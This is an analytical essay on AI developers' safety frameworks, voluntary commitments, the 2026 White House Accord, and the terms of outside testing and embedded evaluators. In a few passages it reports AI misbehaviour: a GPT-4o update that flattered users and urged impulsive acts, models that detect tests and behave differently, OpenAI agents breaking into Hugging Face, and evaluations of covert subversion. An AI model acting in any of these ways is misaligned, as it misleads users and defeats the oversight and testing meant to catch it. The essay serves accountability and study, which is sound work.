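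The strength of a promise depends largely on small words like "may". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI could keep that promise without ever shutting anything down. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" have the same effect.

xAI's framework became weaker between its February 2025 draft and the final version in August. In the draft, xAI committed itself to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version it "may notify" law enforcement, and the commitment to outside testing has gone. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, and the final version a month later left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues do not claim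 that the release caused the change, but xAI gave no clear justification for its revisions, so outsiders have no good way to rule it out.

A company can reasonably leave its choice of safeguards open, because nobody knows exactly which ones will work on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a company that commits to one method may later find a better one. But this doesn't justify leaving open whether the company will act at all.

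Clauses about competitors also weaken a promise. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies with this clause each build a model capable of guiding the same attack, neither model *uniquely* enables it, so neither company has to stop, even though each would have to if it alone had such a model. Anthropic's version 2.2 and OpenAI's framework also let the company consider its rivals' safeguards when deciding how strong its own must be. If several companies do this, one company's lower standard becomes a reason for the others to lower theirs.

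The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company whose rivals are less careful. Filters on one model also achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another. But such a clause makes it much harder to catch a company breaking its word, because an outsider would have to know how capable and well protected the rival models were.

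### How Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. But if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

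On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Keeping the risk acceptably low now falls largely under the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model only in the two situations described above.

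Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for improving safety. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and will grade its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk.

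Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does, so one company cannot remove it by stopping. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It also came to think fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. These reasons are compatible with regulation, and Anthropic says in the same document that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

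Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change. The critic thought the old text had made clear when Anthropic would pause, even if the company could later rewrite it.

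Both have a point. A promise that a company can amend whenever it likes would not have forced it to stop. But because the old promise was clear, Anthropic had to withdraw it publicly and give reasons that people could then debate. The new policy mostly replaces limits on what Anthropic does with requirements about what it discloses. Anthropic could now publish a frank report that a model was dangerous, explain that competitors' models were just as dangerous, and release the model anyway without breaking any promise.

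The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was more sympathetic. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow. GovAI welcomes the new publications but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI is surely right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worse than none, but Anthropic had described this one as a commitment for more than two years, and anyone who relied on it now has reason to discount the next one.

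The timing of the change is also suspicious, though it fits two explanations. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic stated that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic may have dropped its pledge because the pledge was about to restrict it, or because a threshold it could no longer measure well was a poor basis for a pledge.

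Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and not every change weakened it. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that month that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, as any company is.

Since September, the news has been more about the goals than the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company met a goal due in January 2027. The goal was to build an internal method that could break through Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outside researchers it pays to try. Anthropic tested the method against its own programmes for those researchers and itself declared the goal complete. One strength of the goal is that it was specific enough that a failure would have been clear, but the policy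 would not have required Anthropic to hold back a model if it had failed.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. His company's policy relies on its willingness to do so in the situation that seems most likely to arise.

### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

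In July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can check the finding by comparing versions of a company's framework, and the revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support at least part of it.

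OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose any such adjustment publicly. The revised framework still included a commitment to halt development of a model that reached the highest level of capability, "critical", until suitable safeguards were in place.

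The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in September 2025, lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models. The previous version had no such provision. It also gave doubling the pace of AI research from its 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of a dangerous capability, while the new version refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. The company replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so a reader can no longer tell who decides. However, the framework covers a wider range of risks than any of the other 11 that SaferAI studied.

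In its 2025 framework, Meta clearly promised to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

### Whether the field is too young to judge

Companies can fairly reply that low scores are natural in such a young field. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, while the first AI framework dates from 2023. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this. They call their criteria aspirational and say that vague and changing commitments may be appropriate if a framework's purpose is to help a company learn. Such commitments are less suitable if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to them.

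The lack of established methods is a better excuse for some gaps than for others. A framework combining the best text from all 12 companies would score only 39% on analysing risk, which includes setting a tolerance and measurable thresholds. The methods for this may not exist yet, and it would be unfair to blame a company for failing to adopt them. The same combined framework would score 75% on governance, which includes risk officers, audits and board oversight, but the median company scored 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had these arrangements for a long time, and adopting them does not require new AI science.

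The field's youth is also a poor excuse for weakening a framework. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI committed to a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk as they emerged, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. That commitment was gone by the time SaferAI scored the company's framework in 2025.

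## Checking whether promises were kept

A framework's wording shows what a company promised, but not whether it kept the promise. Promises to governments are a good place to practise checking, because many companies signed the same text and outsiders have had time to look for results. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

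### From a promise to a verdict

Official promises tend to make several claims in one paragraph, and a checker has to separate them. In one passage of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for example, the companies agreed to mark AI-made pictures and sound with a watermark or a record of origin. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but it need not identify the user. The companies also agreed to develop tools for checking whether a particular item came from their own system.

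The commitment contains three claims. An outsider can test whether the company marks its images, and whether the mark names the service, by generating an image and examining the file. Testing the tool is just as easy if the company lets outsiders use it. The commitment exempts the default voices of AI assistants, so an unmarked one would not violate it.

It is best to decide what evidence would settle each claim before looking for it, because evaluators may be tempted to accept weaker evidence from a company they like. The search should cover technical reports, policies and blog posts up to a fixed date, as well as old copies of web pages, since companies delete material. It is also worth asking the company directly. When MIT Technology Review did this a year after the first signing, six of the seven original signatories replied. Ideally, two people then score the evidence separately and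 compare their scores.

A simple yes or no is often too crude for the result. These examples come from the 2023 commitments:

| What the companies promised | What would settle it | What it means if nothing is public |
|---|---|---|
| To let only staff who need the model's weights have access to them | Access records, or confirmation from an auditor | Unproven |
| To report the safety tests on a significant new model | The report and its date | Broken, if the model is in scope and the results are safe to publish |
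| To "empower" trust and safety teams | Nothing, until someone defines "empower" | Undecidable |

A missing document usually shows only that outsiders cannot confirm that a company kept its promise. The company may, for example, have an excellent programme for catching spies among its staff and good reasons not to describe it. The exception is a promise to publish something, which the company breaks by not publishing it.

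A company should not be excused indefinitely because it is "unproven" whether it kept a promise. It can often let an auditor confirm that a programme exists without revealing how the programme works. If it has had years to do so and has not, outsiders can't say that it broke its promise, but they have no reason to credit it with keeping the promise.

### How 16 companies scored on the 2023 commitments

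Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

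The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%.

Each indicator counts equally, so a commitment with seven indicators affects the score more than one with two. OpenAI met all 13 indicators across the commitments on red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and marking AI-made content. It met 2 of 3 on the security of model weights, 5 of 7 on public reporting, 3 of 4 on research into risks to society, and 2 of 3 on helping with society's greatest challenges. Its total was 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85% and the average company 49%.

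The five points that OpenAI missed are more informative than its total. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, an empowered trust and safety team, or support for helping citizens understand AI's nature, limits and impact. OpenAI had not promised to publish evidence on these three, so the lack of it does not prove that OpenAI broke its promises. The other two points were for reporting a model's limitations and its appropriate uses, which OpenAI had promised to do publicly. The point for limitations was a judgement call. The system card for OpenAI's o1 model, a document reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards, described several safety problems, but the researchers did not consider it a comprehensive account of the model's limitations.

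So OpenAI's score of 83% does not mean that it broke 17% of its promises. It also does not mean that OpenAI fully kept the other 83%, because the researchers gave points for constructive steps even if the company also did something that worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

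Some companies also received points for promises that did not apply to them. Anthropic scored 24 out of 30, including all four points for marking AI-made pictures and sound, although it did not make models that produced either. Removing those four points from both its score and the total would give it 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%.

The most alarming result concerns the protection of model weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but elsewhere the same paper gives the average as 22.9%. The two figures differ because they treat Palantir, a data-analysis company, differently. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models, while the 17% figure is only correct if Palantir gets zero. Leaving Palantir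 out, which seems fairest, gives 8 of 45 possible points, or 18%.

The low average mostly reflects a lack of public disclosure. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so a company can evidently disclose something useful without giving much away. Meta's zero needs a different caveat, because the commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta had already published the weights of its main models.

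The scores also can't show whether signing changed any company's behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so anyway to sell the models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The commitments may have pushed the Forum's members to do more, but it is at least as likely that they were already doing more of this work when they signed.

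The scores describe the companies at the end of 2024, when their flagship models were o1 and Claude 3.5, both now long out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 additional security controls to protect its weights, so its score of 2 out of 3 on that commitment is a poor guide to its security today. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the voluntary commitments remained in place. Early in 2025 Anthropic removed references to them from its website, then told reporters that it still stood by them. Wang and colleagues later praised an Anthropic web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps the company says it has taken. The page helps a checker know where to look, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments.

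### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

More recent evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts in AI research and governance graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). The table shows the overall result and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

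| Company | Overall | Points | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
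| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

Unlike the White House study, the index rates companies against its reviewers' own idea of good practice, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still fail. This makes the index useful for spotting companies that promise very little, but less useful for deciding whether a company broke a promise. The institute does, however, count the retreat from pause pledges against the leading companies.

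Averaging hides differences between categories and disagreement between reviewers. Anthropic's overall C+, for example, combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that all seven reviewers thought the company was mediocre or that some rated it highly and others poorly. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked. This lets an expert discount a trivial indicator, but nobody else can reproduce the result, whereas anyone can recalculate OpenAI's 25 out of 30.

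The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The point scores support a broad grouping, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, and Meta ahead of the rest.

The institute's campaigning could also affect the grades. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company's leaders could reject that statement for respectable reasons, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the institute. Another indicator is whether the company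 answered the institute's survey.

These are two of the ten indicators in one of the six areas. If everything counted equally, they would make up about 3% of the overall grade, too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI. The survey may matter more, because the answers also served as evidence for other indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and they received the five highest grades. The grades alone don't show whether this is because open companies are also safer, or because the companies that replied got credit for work that others do but did not describe.

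### The Seoul commitments and late safety documents

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. Their promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check because it had a deadline, the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The six signatories that SaferAI found without a framework had all missed the deadline for publishing one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name of Zhipu, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral, another original signatory, to publish a full one. Z.ai had promised to publish a framework, so the lack of one shows that it broke its promise. The institute describes Z.ai as leaving safety largely to Chinese government guidance. Following that guidance may well make its models safer, but it does not fulfil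 the promise.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it said it would revise within three months. It took six.

The other Seoul commitments are harder to check. Signatories agreed to be open about how they carried them out, except where openness would increase risk or would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company decides when these exceptions apply. Critics have therefore focused on whether companies publish a system card when they release a model, which is easier to observe. In three cases from 2025, judging whether a company had kept its promise depended heavily on the wording of the promise and on the company's answer.

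Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for this kind of document. It said the release was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later, before general availability. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, because the public was already using the model and could be harmed by it as easily as by a full release. But neither the White House text nor the Seoul text set a deadline for publishing a report, so the delay was poor practice but only arguably a breach.

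OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that it would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments give this answer some support. The July 2023 version, which OpenAI signed, covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, and the September 2023 version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1, so it owed no report under the later wording. It also published some safety results for the model the following month. The promise itself was weak, because it let a company release a widely used product without reporting on it, provided that the company already had something more powerful.

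xAI had no such answer when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, because this was its most powerful model. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results until its model card came out in August, about six weeks after the release. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so the relevant promise is the one it made in Seoul to be open about how it assesses risks. For those six weeks, people were using the model with only an adviser's word that the tests had taken place.

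These cases differ in seriousness. Google was late, OpenAI was probably outside the terms of its promise, and xAI released its strongest model with nothing outsiders could check. To keep such a record for newer models, a reader needs only the release date, the date of the card, the exact scope of the promise and the company's explanation.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four parts, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company will:

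- run "robust internal controls" to monitor its models, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and that problems are fixed
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports

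Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments, which also work well as tests of the Accord. A commitment should be precise about its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should target the companies it suits, and the public should be able to verify it.

The Accord is precise in some places and vague in others. Whether a company has a board committee or an outside auditor is a factual question. But "robust" is as vague as anything in the 2023 text, and "independent" could mean several things, since a company that picks and pays its auditor might still call the auditor independent. The clause on hacking is clearer than it first appears, because if a signatory's model broke into another organisation's computers without anyone intending it, the controls would have failed to do exactly what the company promised.

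The Accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which applied almost the same text to frontier developers and to companies that barely trained models. It concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, and most of the signatories clearly do. Nvidia fits less well because, although it develops models, its main business is selling the chips that the others use, and the Accord has nothing specific on chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first to sign in 2023, have not signed the Accord.

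Verification is the weakest part of the accord. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to check compliance, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Each company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's board, and none of the accord's four parts requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

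The same gap existed three years earlier, when the first companies signed in July 2023. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The new Accord improves on this by requiring every signatory to have an auditor and a committee to receive the findings. A serious auditor who reports to serious directors could do a lot of good in private, but outsiders would have to take the company's word for it.

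As an inexpensive remedy, Wang and colleagues suggested that each company publish a report, six months after signing, on what it has done about each commitment and whether it would have done the same anyway. On that timetable the Accord's signatories would report at the end of March 2027, but none of the Accord's four parts requires them to.

The signatories have since agreed to some dates. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carried Reuters' account of the White House statement:

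| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | To "aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the Accord much easier to check, but because it says "aim to", a company could miss the last one without breaking its promise. The White House listed SpaceX at the meeting, while the Accord names xAI, so someone will need to establish which company's board has to provide the committee.

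None of the deadlines had passed by early December, and no signatory appears to have publicly named its auditor. If a company still hasn't named one in January, that alone will not prove a breach, because the companies agreed to hire an auditor but didn't promise to say who it is. Journalists and investors can ask for the name, and a company that has hired an auditor would have little reason to refuse.

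The Accord leaves open whether its steps should later become law, but one signatory, Anthropic, has already proposed firmer rules. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress under which outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each large developer. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and report on new models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. The bill would supply much of what the Accord lacks, including public reporting and an official body to receive reports of problems. It is still an early draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress, and it would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

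## Judging tests, technical standards and outside audits

The White House Accord and Anthropic's draft bill both rely on outsiders to examine a company's models or controls. The claim "an independent evaluator tested the model" can describe a team that spent two days with selected records or one with its own desks inside the company. Readers can better tell the difference by following a model through its release and asking what outsiders could confirm at each step.

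### From the first test to the system card

A company first tests for itself what a new model can do and how it behaves. For an important model, it may then invite outside testers. Managers decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes a system card.

| Step | What outsiders can check | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Scores on public tests, by running them again on the released model | Which tests the company ran but did not report |
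| External testing | Any report the tester publishes | What the company withheld from the tester |
| Decision | The release date and the official reason | Who objected, and why managers overruled them |
| System card | Its date, and whether it covers what the company promised | Whether it leaves out bad results |

Repeating a test can still give a misleading result, because a company could submit a version that behaves better than the one customers get, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars for emissions tests. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this "Volkswagen problem" in an interview for the legal publication Lawfare. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intended to cheat.

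### The ChatGPT update that passed its tests

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of a release decision that went wrong. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

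The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model is trained to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which each looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

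The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

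Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an early trial with volunteers, and to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as big ones. Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes, and they can measure flattery, but they can't tell whether testers' misgivings now have more influence.

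OpenAI's account embarrasses the company, which is a good reason to believe it. But users could see only the flattery, and they learned about the testers' doubts because OpenAI chose to tell them. They could not have learned about those doubts from a system card, because OpenAI wrote system cards for major launches and regarded this as a fairly subtle update.

### How much companies disclose

Most people who judge a release have only what the company publishes. Each year, a Stanford-led team scores how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.

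Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models, including training data, efforts to reduce risk and economic impact. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest, although it is not a frontier company. The index measures openness, not safety. Companies that sell to other businesses did much better than the rest, perhaps because their customers ask harder questions. The index reports that these companies averaged around five times as many points on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power.

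The fall in the average score overstates the decline. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. That edition also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These changes could lower the average even if every company had stayed the same. However, Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and the new indicators seem unlikely to explain all of that.

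Asking companies directly for information seems to get them to disclose more. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), 14 developers each prepared a report on their model and could contest their scores. The paper found that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16 indicators.

### The terms of outside testing

An outside tester can see more than the public, but only what its agreement with the company allows. The investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows how restrictive the terms can be. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the site in July 2026. OpenAI invited researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit.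 The work took six days over three visits, and the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after they had pointed out gaps.

Giving a small team more records doesn't help much if nobody has time to read them. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

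A tester may also see the model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version shortly before public release. A model can do serious damage long before that, while the company is training it or using it internally. The danger also depends on things no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company monitors every use of the model. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would gain from the access it asks for, but the Hugging Face attack, which happened well before any public release, supports its argument.

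Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but an AI company's confidential information may include the facts that show how dangerous a model is.

An evaluator that upsets a company may also not be invited back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face and praised the access they eventually received. They also said that the risk of discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They edited its emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Their admission suggests that even careful evaluators soften their reports a little when access depends on the company's goodwill.

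Outside assessors produce better evidence when they work under better terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Over 11 weeks, the team studied internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. That figure is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

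Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers speed up too. That is a reasonable safety argument, but a company protecting its trade secrets would make it too. The terms at least allowed METR to disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted evidence.

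The same access let METR check one of Anthropic's public statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference matters because doubling the pace of progress is one part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

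METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have discovered this by testing Claude from outside. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

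### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

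Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

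OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal, both between the two companies and within each:

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assessing risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six staff with access similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
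| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Checking whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
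| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without much further detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo's assignment is the easiest to judge because Apollo will check four specific claims. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which one clear counterexample would refute. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run, but METR sets its own priorities within that limit.

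These are serious evaluators doing useful work, but OpenAI has not yet given them what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones is harsher about the programme, but its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

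The rules on interviews matter because staff often know things the documents leave out. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is reasonable, because one employee can easily be mistaken. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Outside readers should look for such notes in Apollo's reports.

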